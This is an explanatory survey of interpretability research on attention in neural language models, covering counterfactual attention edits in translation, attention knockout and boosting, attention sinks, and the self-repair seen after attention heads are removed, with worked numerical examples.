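Serrano and Smith edited attention in text classifiers in 2019. Later that year, in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar edited it in a German-to-English model with the same general design as the one in Seq2Seq-Vis. In one example, the model is about to translate "verfügbar" as "accessible" and attends mostly to "verfügbar". When Moradi and colleagues removed all weight from this word and gave most of it to "alle" (everyone), the model still chose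 "accessible".

They edited one output position at a time and kept the rest of the translation fixed, so no edit could affect later words. At each position, they checked whether the model would still choose the same word. They call a set of weights counterfactual if its largest weight falls on a different source word than before, because a reader of the attention map would then give a contradictory explanation.

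They changed the weights in seven ways. Three were meant to produce counterfactual weights, and the others to show how much the model depends on attention. To remove the top word, they set its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Later work on transformers calls this attention knockout. The results cover 139,465 tokens, of which 32% are content words and 68% are function words. The function words include words such as "the" and "is", punctuation, and the end-of-sentence token.

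| Change to the weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 33% | 6% |
| Make them uniform | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the top word | 52% | 15% |
| *At least one of these three* | *68%* | *21%* |
| Set all weights to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Use only the encoder's last state | 20% | 2% |
| Use only the top word | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the top weight, make the others uniform | 86% | 86% |

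The row in italics gives the main result. The output stayed the same under a contradictory set of weights for 68% of function words and 21% of content words, or about 53% of all tokens. The true shares are probably higher, since Moradi and colleagues tried only three kinds of counterfactual weights. Their test is also more lenient than Jain and Wallace's, because it only requires the model to choose the same word. If the probability of "accessible" fell from 0.90 to 0.45 and no other word overtook it, the output would still count as unchanged.

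Function words stay unchanged more often because the model can largely predict them from the English it has already written. Some content words seem to be predictable in the same way. With contradictory weights, 88% of the occurrences of "bit", 87% of "course" and 73% of "states" stayed unchanged, compared with 46% of "people" and 29% of "just". The first three often complete phrases such as "a little bit", "of course" and "United States".

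But the model does need some information from the source. With all the attention weights set to zero, it lost every content word, and the only function words it kept were commas. Moradi and colleagues infer that the decoder is very good at predicting commas on its own. The translations contain 8,582 commas, about 9% of the function words, and the model kept that same share. However, a decoder that responded to the missing input by choosing a comma at every position would have had the same score, so the result may not be due to any skill at predicting commas.

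### Translations that stop early

With contradictory attention weights, the model still produced the end-of-sentence token, which stops the translation, in 94% of the token's 6,748 occurrences. Moradi and colleagues point to earlier work that found hidden units that track the length of the translation, and suggest that these units trigger the stop. They warn developers not to use attention weights to debug translations that end too soon.

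Suppose a model translates the first half of a sentence and then stops. A developer sees in the attention map that the stop token attends to a comma in the middle of the source, and concludes that the model treated the comma as the end of the sentence. The 94% figure gives her good reason to doubt this, since the model would probably have stopped even if the attention had been on other words. Replacing the stop token with another word and letting the model continue, as in a prefix decode, would show whether it can translate the rest. Comparing the scores of the short and full translations would show whether the model scores the short one higher, as Stahlberg and Byrne's models did when they gave the highest score to an empty translation.

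She should not rule out attention altogether, however. Most of the 6,748 stop tokens presumably stand at the proper end of a sentence, and Moradi and colleagues do not report premature ones separately. Their edits also leave earlier steps alone. In this model the decoder's state at each step depends on the attention result of the step before:

sₜ = f(yₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, cₜ₋₁)

If the model never attended to the second half of the source, its state when it stops already reflects that omission. Changing the attention weights at the last position cannot undo the omission, so the model would still stop, even though attention had helped to cause the stop.

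### Why outputs survive

Different weights can produce exactly the same mixture. Suppose that three words have the states 1, 2 and 3. Putting all the weight on the second word gives 2, and so does splitting it equally between the first and the third:

0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 2

0.5 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Everything after the attention step is then identical too, and no test of the output could tell the two sets of weights apart.

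Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) worked out when it must be possible to change the attention weights without changing the output, in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. With n words and states of d numbers each, there are n unknown weights. These must reproduce the d numbers in the mixture and sum to one, which makes d + 1 conditions. If n is greater than d + 1, there are more unknowns than conditions, so infinitely many other solutions exist.

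The weights must also stay non-negative, but this still leaves room to change them. With weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) on the same three states, adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) preserves both the sum of the weights and the mixture, because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 and 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 0. The weights can change in this way until one of them reaches zero, at (0.5, 0, 0.5) in one direction and (0, 1, 0) in the other. Since a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, some movement is always possible. The proof can fail only when one word has practically all the weight. With weights of (1, 0, 0), for example, the mixture is 1, and any weight on the other words would raise it.

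Longer texts therefore leave more freedom to change the weights without changing the output. In BERT, a transformer for analysing text, each attention head works with vectors of 64 numbers, so different weights can produce the same output in texts of more than 65 tokens. Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on a head's output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, the raw weights show a peak of attention to the token that separates sentences, but this peak disappears in effective attention.

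*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that there is less freedom to change the weights than this proof suggests. A transformer computes each score from two short vectors, a query for the current position and a key for the position it attends to. The size of these vectors limits which grids of weights a head can produce, so the model cannot produce some of the alternatives that would leave the output unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection about weights that no trained model would assign. Bhardwaj and colleagues still conclude that the weights are often not unique.

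Naim and Asher try to defend attention as an explanation by choosing one set of weights, which they call efficient attention, from all those that give the same mixture. They claim to prove that, unlike effective attention, it never contains negative weights. But for the states 1, 2 and 3 with weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), their procedure gives roughly (0.76, 0.33, −0.09), which contradicts the claim. So although efficient attention is unique, it cannot always be read as a set of proportions.

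In translation, an exactly unchanged mixture explains few of the cases where the model kept the same word after its attention weights were edited. Moradi and colleagues' model used states of 500 numbers each, and they excluded sentences of more than 50 tokens. A second set of weights giving the same mixture would have to meet 501 conditions (500 to match the mixture and one to make the weights sum to 1) with at most 50 unknowns, so there may be no such set. The edits almost certainly changed the mixture without changing the word the model chose.

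Keeping the output unchanged is much easier in a two-class model, because the final layer reduces the mixture to the single number θ · c. Other weights only have to reproduce this number and sum to one, so alternatives exist for practically every text of at least three words. Randomly shuffled weights are very unlikely to reproduce the output exactly, and they reproduce it approximately only if many states contain similar information.

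The tolerance is greatest when the model is confident. If θ · c falls from −4.6 to −6.0, the probability falls from 0.010 to 0.002, which is within Jain and Wallace's limit of 0.01. A fall of 1.4 from zero would take the probability from 0.50 to 0.20. In translation, as in the invented example of "accessible", the chosen word can lose much of its lead before another replaces it.

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) provides evidence that the hidden states of recurrent classifiers are similar. It measured how closely the states align with their average direction, on a scale where 1 means they all point the same way. The values ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets, far above those for random vectors. For example, if each state in a short review would give a score of −4.5, −4.6 or −4.7 on its own, any attention weights would produce a probability between 0.009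 and 0.011. The attention map could then highlight any word without affecting the classification.

Efficient attention does not help in these cases, because it is unique only for a given mixture, and different mixtures can lead to the same output. Naim and Asher report that different efficient weights gave different predictions, but they tested only one drastic change per text, replacing each weight with one minus its value. This provides little evidence about the many other changes that could keep θ · c the same.

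### What an unchanged output refutes

If editing the attention weights leaves the output unchanged, and everything else in the run stays the same, then the original weights were not necessary for that output at that step. This refutes the inference from the attention map that the model chose "accessible" because it was attending to "verfügbar". The model had enough information to choose the word without attending to "verfügbar".

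The source word may still have been necessary, because the recurrent encoder has already mixed information about "verfügbar" into the states of neighbouring words, and editing the attention weights does not remove it from those states. Testing whether the word is necessary requires deleting or replacing it in the source sentence and running the encoder again.

An unchanged output also does not show that the original weights were insufficient. Moradi and colleagues' results provide evidence on both necessity and sufficiency. The model preserved 71% of function words when it had only the top-weighted state, and 52% when that state was removed. The top state was therefore sufficient but not necessary for at least 23% of function words. For content words, the model preserved 83% with only the top state and lost 85% without it, so the top state was both sufficient and necessary for at least 68%.

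Attention is a much better guide here than the paper's overall conclusion suggests. When the model produces a content word, its choice usually does depend on the source position with the largest weight. The attention map is less reliable for function words, which make up about 87% of the survivals.

An unchanged output is also weak evidence unless the experimenter has predicted what should change. Jain and Wallace expected very different weights to alter the output, but there is no reason to expect this when a review is hostile throughout and the new weights only shift attention to another part of it. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) uses a stricter design on the text-generating transformers GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and OPT. It first verifies that the edit has redistributed 16 to 24% of the attention, then tests whether the behaviour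 changes in the predicted direction. If the behaviour does not change as predicted, the result is evidence against a specific claim about what the attention was doing.

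## Blocking and boosting attention in transformers

Moradi and colleagues had a single attention step to edit for each output word. In a transformer, information from a word can still pass through many other heads after one is edited, so researchers who want to cut the word off block attention to it in every head of several layers at once. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) called this attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took the idea from genetics, where biologists disable a gene to find out what it does.

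### How a model recalls a fact

Their prompts name a subject and a relation and stop just before the answer. After "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the next token should be "Apple". They tested GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). For each model, they drew about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

A model predicts the answer from the vector at the last position, here "by". Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Information about Beats Music can therefore reach "by" only through attention.

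Geva and colleagues blocked this transfer by setting the last position's attention scores for the subject to minus infinity in all heads of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They measured how much the answer's probability changed, then moved this window of layers along the network and repeated the test at each layer. They also tested blocking attention to the other words in the prompt, which express the relation.

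Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% (for example, from 0.50 to 0.20). Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position earlier than the subject does, whichever the prompt mentions first.

The researchers used the logit lens, a passive explanation technique, to find out what the subject's vector contains by then. They projected the vector onto the vocabulary as if it came from the final layer. For "Iron Man", the top-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the middle-upper layers, almost half of the top 50 tokens at the subject's last position were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Setting the output of the early MLPs to zero at that position cut this share by about 88%, while doing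 the same to the attention parts cut it by less than 30%.

From these results they inferred that the model recalls a fact in three steps. First, early MLPs add facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Next, the relation reaches the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers retrieve the fact that fits the relation. In GPT-2, the answer was the top token in at least one attention update to the last position for 68.2% of prompts. Blocking attention to the subject cut this to 30.2%. The heads do more than copy the subject's top token, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector.

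The knockouts are good evidence for the two transfers and their order. If blocking merely disrupted the network, it would be hard to explain why its effect peaks in different layers for the two groups of words. It is less certain what the model transfers, because the logit lens gives only an approximation, especially in early layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. They also used only prompts the model answered correctly, so the three steps describe successful recall and may not explain errors.

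### Other models and languages

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the work on the subject's vector with 17 models. They zeroed the output of either the attention part or the MLP at the subject's last token, across five consecutive layers. The early MLPs again contributed most to recalling facts in GPT and LLaMA models, but the earliest attention layers contributed more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model is a retrained version of Qwen, so it adds little independent evidence.

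Another pair of tests on the Qwen and DeepSeek models gave conflicting results. When Choe and colleagues corrupted the subject and then restored the early attention outputs, much of the answer's probability returned. But when they restored the hidden state and left only the attention output corrupted, the probability barely fell. They concluded that the second test had failed to suppress attention properly. Alternatively, early attention may be sufficient but not necessary for recall in these models, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a component that needs only one of its two inputs.

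These tests concern how the model builds up the subject's vector, not the order in which relation and subject reach the last position. Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on that order in *Paths Not Taken*. They applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-3B, using 2,862 facts in six languages. At layer 16, the relation (for example, "religion") was the top token at the last position for 43.30% of English prompts and 32.65% of prompts in the other languages. Correct answers became more common from layer 15 and peaked at layer 21.

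The relation arrives at similar layers in all six languages, but less reliably outside English. When the model answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer usually appeared first and was replaced by the Japanese answer only in the last layers. So recall in other languages includes a translation step that Geva and colleagues could not have seen with English prompts. Lu and colleagues observed this order without blocking attention, so their results are consistent with the 2023 account but are not a causal test of it.

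### What happens to the remaining weights

As in the "die Katze schläft" example, blocking a word raises the weights on the others. Suppose the last position gives a weight of 0.6 to the first token, 0.3 to the subject and 0.1 to a third position. If we block the subject, the remaining weights sum to 0.7, and the softmax scales them up:

0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857

0.1 / 0.7 = 0.143

If the answer's probability then falls, the cause could be the missing subject or the extra weight on the other two positions.

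Researchers can avoid this rescaling by leaving the weights alone and setting the subject's value vector to zero. A short calculation shows how the two edits differ. Let a be the weight on the edited position, v its value, and m the weighted average of all the other values. The head's original result is

c = av + (1 − a)m

Blocking the position leaves only m, so the result changes by a(m − v). This has the same effect as replacing the value with the average of the others. Setting the value to zero instead changes the result by −av. The next table assumes values of 0.1 for the first token, 5 for the subject and 2 for the third position.

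| Edit | Weight on first token | Weight on subject | Weight on third position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.76 |
| Block the subject | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.37 |
| Set the subject's value to zero | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.26 |
| Block the first token | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 4.25 |
| Set the first token's value to zero | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.70 |

Blocking attention to the subject and setting its value to zero give similar results, because most of the released attention weight goes to a token whose value is close to zero. For the first token, setting its value to zero makes almost no difference, but blocking attention to it more than doubles the result.

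### Attention sinks

A weight of 0.6 on the first token is realistic. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured attention in six language models of about 7 billion parameters. On average, between 63.9% and 79.5% of the attention from a prompt's last token went to the first token and the last token itself. The first token is often just a start-of-text marker with no meaning of its own.

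An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many positions. One explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is useful. If the head puts most of its weight on a token whose value vector is near zero, it adds almost nothing to the running vector.

But some sinks do contribute information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that process images as sequences of small patches. They found two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention map: null sinks, which have very small values, and broadcast sinks, which have values of ordinary size and add roughly the same vector to many positions.

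Setting the value of a null sink to zero had little effect on the model's final vectors, while blocking attention to it changed them much more, as in the example above. With broadcast sinks, both edits changed the vectors substantially. Blocking a null sink changes the output because attention weight moves to other tokens, but a researcher who saw the change might wrongly conclude that the model needed information from the sink.

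However, setting the value to zero is not always the less disruptive edit. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both edits on the start token of π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. In one early layer, this token received 78% of the attention from the positions that plan the robot's movements. Its value vector in that layer had a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for text tokens. By these measures, the token looks like a null sink.

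The table shows how the edits changed the planned movements, and how often the simulated robot then completed tasks such as closing a fridge.

| Edit to the start token | Median change in planned movements | Successes out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Block attention to it | 0.036 | 116 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.238 | 140 |
| Use its value from another scene | 0.003 | 107 |

Setting the token's value to zero changed the robot's movements more than six times as much as blocking the token did. Swapping in the value from another scene had almost no effect, so the token evidently contributes nearly the same vector whatever the robot sees, and the movements depend on that vector. A small value can therefore have a considerable effect after passing through the whole network, which the arithmetic for a single head does not capture.

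Zhou and colleagues propose a different way to switch off a head, which is to restrict the last token's attention to the first token and itself, the two positions that already receive most of it. The head can no longer bring in information from other words. The edit still changes the attention weights, but towards a pattern that is common in unedited runs.

### Routes that a knockout leaves open

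A knockout blocks attention only between the chosen positions in the chosen layers. If it covers nine layers in the middle of GPT-2, the other 39 can still pass information from the subject to the last position. Information that reached the last position before those nine layers also stays in its running vector. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at a time to reduce this leakage, but acknowledge that it can still occur.

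Information can also pass indirectly through other words. In "Beats Music is owned by", the position of "owned" can attend to "Music", and "by" can then attend to "owned". Blocking attention from "by" to "Beats Music" doesn't block this indirect path.

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, found evidence of such a detour in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that answers questions about images. They asked it to count objects of a given colour. When the model gave only the final answer, they observed no loss of accuracy from blocking attention from the answer to the image. They also blocked attention from the question to the image, from a chosen layer to the end of the network, and observed a loss only when the block began before about layer 44. The model had apparently gathered the information it needed from the image while processing the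 question, and the answer could then get it from the question's vectors.

When the model reasoned in writing before it answered, blocking the image from the start of the response did lower accuracy. The loss was about a third smaller if the block began after 32 tokens, and small if it began after 64. If the prompt listed the objects and their colours, blocking the image did not change overall accuracy. A description of similar length without the colours did not prevent the loss. So text can replace the image, but only if it includes the facts needed to answer the question.

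Osaka and colleagues therefore warn that zero loss of accuracy does not show that the image information is absent or unused. Besides these detours, later parts of the network may make up for what the knockout removed, an effect known as self-repair. A large fall in accuracy is more informative, because a detour can hide the model's dependence on a connection but does not explain why blocking that connection lowers accuracy. Even then, part of the fall may come from the change in the remaining weights.

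### Blocking attention to repair errors

So far the aim has been to learn how a model produces correct answers. Researchers also try to fix wrong answers by blocking attention, and they then need to know how many correct answers the same edit makes wrong.

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave models one relevant image, up to five irrelevant ones, and a multiple-choice question such as "Where is the wineglass?". The irrelevant images made the models less accurate. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding five lowered accuracy by 13.1 percentage points, and telling the model which image to use recovered only 2.3 points. Most of the errors were therefore not due to choosing the wrong image.

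They then blocked various connections in layers 9 to 17 of this model's 28 layers. They tested each knockout on 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly without the irrelevant images but wrongly with them, and on 4,118 that it answered correctly in both cases. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose it for every rotation of the options. The last column below gives approximate question counts, calculated from the rounded percentages.

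| Blocked attention | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all positions to the irrelevant images | 56% | 5% | +1,100 |
| From the text to the irrelevant images | 47% | 5% | +900 |
| From the answer position to the irrelevant images | 3% | 2% | about 0 |
| From every image to everything before it | 10% | 57% | −2,100 |

Blocking attention from the text to the irrelevant images fixed nearly half of the errors. Blocking it from the answer position alone fixed almost none, which suggests that the distracting information first enters the question's vectors and reaches the answer from there. Osaka and colleagues observed the same kind of indirect route with relevant images.

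The knockout in the last row comes from an earlier proposal to stop images from influencing one another. It fixed about 230 errors but broke more than 2,300 correct answers. Reporting only the repairs would have made it look mildly useful. The damage may be partly due to blocking an attention sink, since the edit also cuts images off from the start of the prompt. The share of errors it fixed ranged from 4% on one benchmark to 53% on another.

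The net figures leave out questions that the model already got wrong without the irrelevant images, so they do not measure the change in overall accuracy. The knockout requires someone to label the irrelevant images in advance. For practical use, Huynh and colleagues instead trained the model to give the same answers with and without the irrelevant images. With five such images, this raised accuracy on the strict measure from 51.4% to 67.0%.

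Zhou and colleagues used their method of restricting attention to correct errors with negation. After "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model may give "frog" a higher probability than "dog". Across 648 prompts of this kind, Llama-3.1 gave the correct word the higher probability in only 50.5% of cases. But inserting "not" shifted the relative probabilities toward the correct word in 97.4% of cases, so the model was responding to "not", though often too weakly.

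They then restricted the last token's attention to the first token and itself, from a chosen layer to the end of the network. At the best layer, Llama-3.1's accuracy rose to 67.8%, and Mistral's rose from 45.2% to 65.9%. They chose the layer using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, so these gains are somewhat optimistic.

For Llama-3.1, the gain is about 112 more correct answers. Overall accuracy would be the same whether the edit fixed 112 errors and broke nothing, or fixed 200 and broke 88 answers that had been correct. Zhou and colleagues did check matching prompts without the negation, and accuracy on those stayed close to its original level.

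The choice of layers mattered in this model. Restricting attention around layer 14 made the model much worse at negation, while doing so around layer 17 made it better. One wide window covering both might have shown little change because the opposite effects could offset each other.

### Boosting attention

An experimenter can also increase attention to the words that should matter. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, PASTA. The user marks part of the prompt, such as an instruction. In selected heads, the program multiplies the attention weights on unmarked tokens by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. Zhang and colleagues selected the heads by testing them one at a time on sample tasks and keeping those where the boost helped most. They reported an average accuracy gain of 22% for LLaMA-7B across four tasks, compared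 with prompts that included worked examples.

*Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues, 2025) simplified the method by skipping the selection of heads and multiplying the weights on the instruction by a constant throughout the network. Guardieiro and colleagues reported that this controlled the output better than ordinary prompting or adding steering vectors to the model's internal states. The restriction that Zhou and colleagues applied to negation prompts in 2026 can also be seen as an extreme boost, because it gives all the attention in a head to two tokens.

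Boosting and blocking are versions of the same edit. Multiplying a token's weight by M before rescaling is equivalent to adding the logarithm of M to its attention score:

M · exp(s) = exp(s + ln M)

If M is greater than 1, the edit boosts the token. If M is 0, the logarithm is minus infinity and the edit is a knockout. Multiplying all the unmarked weights by 0.01, as PASTA does, is the same as multiplying the marked ones by 100. Here is the effect on the subject in the earlier example:

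| M | Weight on first token | Weight on subject | Weight on third position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (knockout) | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.37 |
| 1 (no edit) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.273 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 3.53 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.977 | 0.003 | 4.89 |

A strong boost also takes nearly all the weight away from the sink. A head that added very little to the running vector may then add a lot, and later layers may receive a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. This is a good reason to select heads carefully and to count the answers the boost breaks as well as those it repairs.

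### Does a repair identify the cause?

A boost can correct an answer even when attention did not cause the error. Suppose a model follows the instruction "Answer in French" in one prompt but not in another. In both prompts, a head gives the instruction a weight of 0.3 and produces a result of 1.76, as in the unedited row of the table. The second prompt contains a long English text that makes an English answer more likely, so the head's result must exceed 3 for the model to answer in French. Multiplying the weight on the instruction by 5 raises the result to 3.53, and the model answers in French. But the unedited weight was the same in both prompts, so it can't explain why the model failed in only one of them.

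Zheng and colleagues improved a robot-control model without establishing why the change worked. When they set the start token's value to zero, successes rose from 107 to 140 out of 250. In a second run the gain was 6 percentage points instead of 13, and halving the value helped almost as much as removing it. The strength of this value tracked the size of the robot's movements in the model they tested, but not in another version. Nothing in these results indicates that the original model attended to the wrong token.

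To show that misplaced attention caused an error, a researcher needs a similar prompt that the model handles correctly. The failed run should give less weight to the relevant words than the successful run does. Copying the successful run's weights into the failed run should correct the answer, and copying in the other direction should produce the error. These are the tests of sufficiency and necessity that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, applied to attention weights. Both tests use weights that the model produced, whereas a boost by a factor of 100 may go far beyond anything in a normal run. Boosting irrelevant words by the same amount would also show whether any large disturbance is enough to change the answer.

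Blocking attention can provide better evidence about the cause of an error than boosting attention can. If blocking attention to an irrelevant image removes an error, the model was probably relying on that connection when it made the error. Boosting adds an influence that was absent from the original run, so its success is weaker evidence of what happened in that run.

Huynh and colleagues' design strengthens this inference because the model answered the same questions correctly before they added the irrelevant images. They therefore knew that the images had caused the errors, and used the knockouts to find out how the distracting information reached the answer. Two of the other knockouts had weak effects, which makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance would have corrected the answers. Attention from the text to the irrelevant images is a well-supported part of the explanation for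 the 47% of errors that disappeared. The remaining 53% may have arisen through other layers or connections. Blocking attention from the text to the irrelevant images in all 28 layers repaired only 57% of the errors.

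## Removing attention heads whose work other parts take over

Besides blocking attention between chosen positions, researchers remove whole attention heads to find out which ones a behaviour depends on. This often reduces the output by much less than the heads were contributing, because other parts of the network change what they add. The best-known example comes from a small model that completes a sentence with a name.

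### Completing a sentence with the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They measured success in logits, the token scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the subject's. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the subject's name.

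Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Early in the circuit, several heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred. Four later heads pass this information to the last position, where it steers attention away from "John". Three name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. When they simulated full attention to a name, each name mover put that name among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

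To test the circuit, they removed all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This preserves what such sentences have in common but removes the information about which name to produce. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4.

Other heads were now copying the name. Wang and colleagues picked out eight of them, using an arbitrary cut-off, and called them backup name movers. In the normal run, four of these had behaved much like name movers but had little effect on the output, two had attended equally to both names, and two had attended mainly to "John". The negative name movers now lowered the right name's score less in total, and one of them began to raise it. Both this change and the copying by other heads therefore contributed to the recovery.

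### Direct effect and total effect

The direct effect of removing a head is the change in the output when every other part keeps its value from the normal run. The total effect is the change when the later parts are free to respond. Suppose a head contributes 3 units to the logit of "Mary". Once it is gone, a later head that had been adding nothing supplies 2.5 units, so the output falls by only 0.5. The difference between the two effects is the self-repair:

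self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5

The fall of 0.5 does not show that the head was idle in the normal run. The next table compares this invented case with two others with the same outputs.

| Case | Head, normal run | Later part, normal run | Later part, head removed | Everything else | Output, normal run | Output, head removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 7 | 6.5 |
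| Counterweight | 3 | −2.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Minor head | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.5 |

In the backup case, the head supplied 3 of the 7 units. The small fall after its removal shows that the model could largely replace the head, but doesn't measure how much the head contributed. The head was nearly idle only in the last case.

In the counterweight case, the later part subtracts 2.5 units because the head has added 3, so removing the head also ends the subtraction. The direct effect is −3 here too, although the later part had cancelled most of the head's contribution to the output. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to look at what the later part was doing before the removal.

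### How much other parts compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether such compensation occurs outside GPT-2. They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct contributions of all later layers changed.

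In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more. Later MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance shifted with depth, and for removals at layer 23 almost all of the response came from the MLPs. Much of the apparent backup is therefore closer to the counterweight case, in which later parts lower the answer's logit less than before.

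Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair arises from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. This Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though DeepMind trained it without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using ordinary training text instead of selected prompts. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. The rest of the network sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. An average such as 70% is therefore a poor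 predictor of self-repair on any one prompt.

### Repair without a backup

Some of the repair requires no other head or neuron to respond. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the running vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains is scaled up. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change for a head whose removal affects nothing else:

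change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the direct effect of the removal is −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so rescaling alone offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 reduction. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

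They also found individual neurons that partly compensate for a removed head. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect, even though the layer has 11,008 neurons. Which neuron did this varied from prompt to prompt.

For true backups, they propose that many heads can perform the same task, and that the first to do so leaves a signal that the task is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head performs the task. The name circuit offers some support, because the backup heads began to copy names when they were given the input that the name movers normally receive. However, they had the impression that no other heads take over from some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, so the idea probably doesn't cover the whole network.

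### Newer and larger models

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is already present before removal, which only reveals it. They studied Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers changed this signal step by step rather than deleting it, moving it from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to its value for the opposite verdict.

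The contributions of 68 of the 81 later components tested changed roughly linearly with the signal, 52 in the opposite direction and 16 in the same direction. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should instead stay flat at first and then rise. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, the contributions of seven of the ten heads that the edit could reach also changed roughly linearly, all in the opposite direction to the signal.

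This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't show that every backup is a counterweight as the table defines it. Ahmad and colleagues use "counterweight" for any component whose contribution rises as the signal weakens. A head that goes from 0 to 1.25 to 2.5 units would qualify, even though it opposed nothing in the normal run. They also chose the 81 components for their links to words for truth and falsity, so the mix may differ in other tasks.

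The amount of repair seems to depend on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed name-copying heads from six Pythia models trained on the same data. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads' direct contributions totalled 0.5 logits.

| Measure, in logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
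| Restored by the rest of the network | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| *Of which: weaker opposition from suppressing heads* | *0.37* | *0.05* |
| Fall in the output | −0.05 (a small rise) | 0.38 |
| Opposition from suppressing heads in the normal run | 1.1 | 0.2 |

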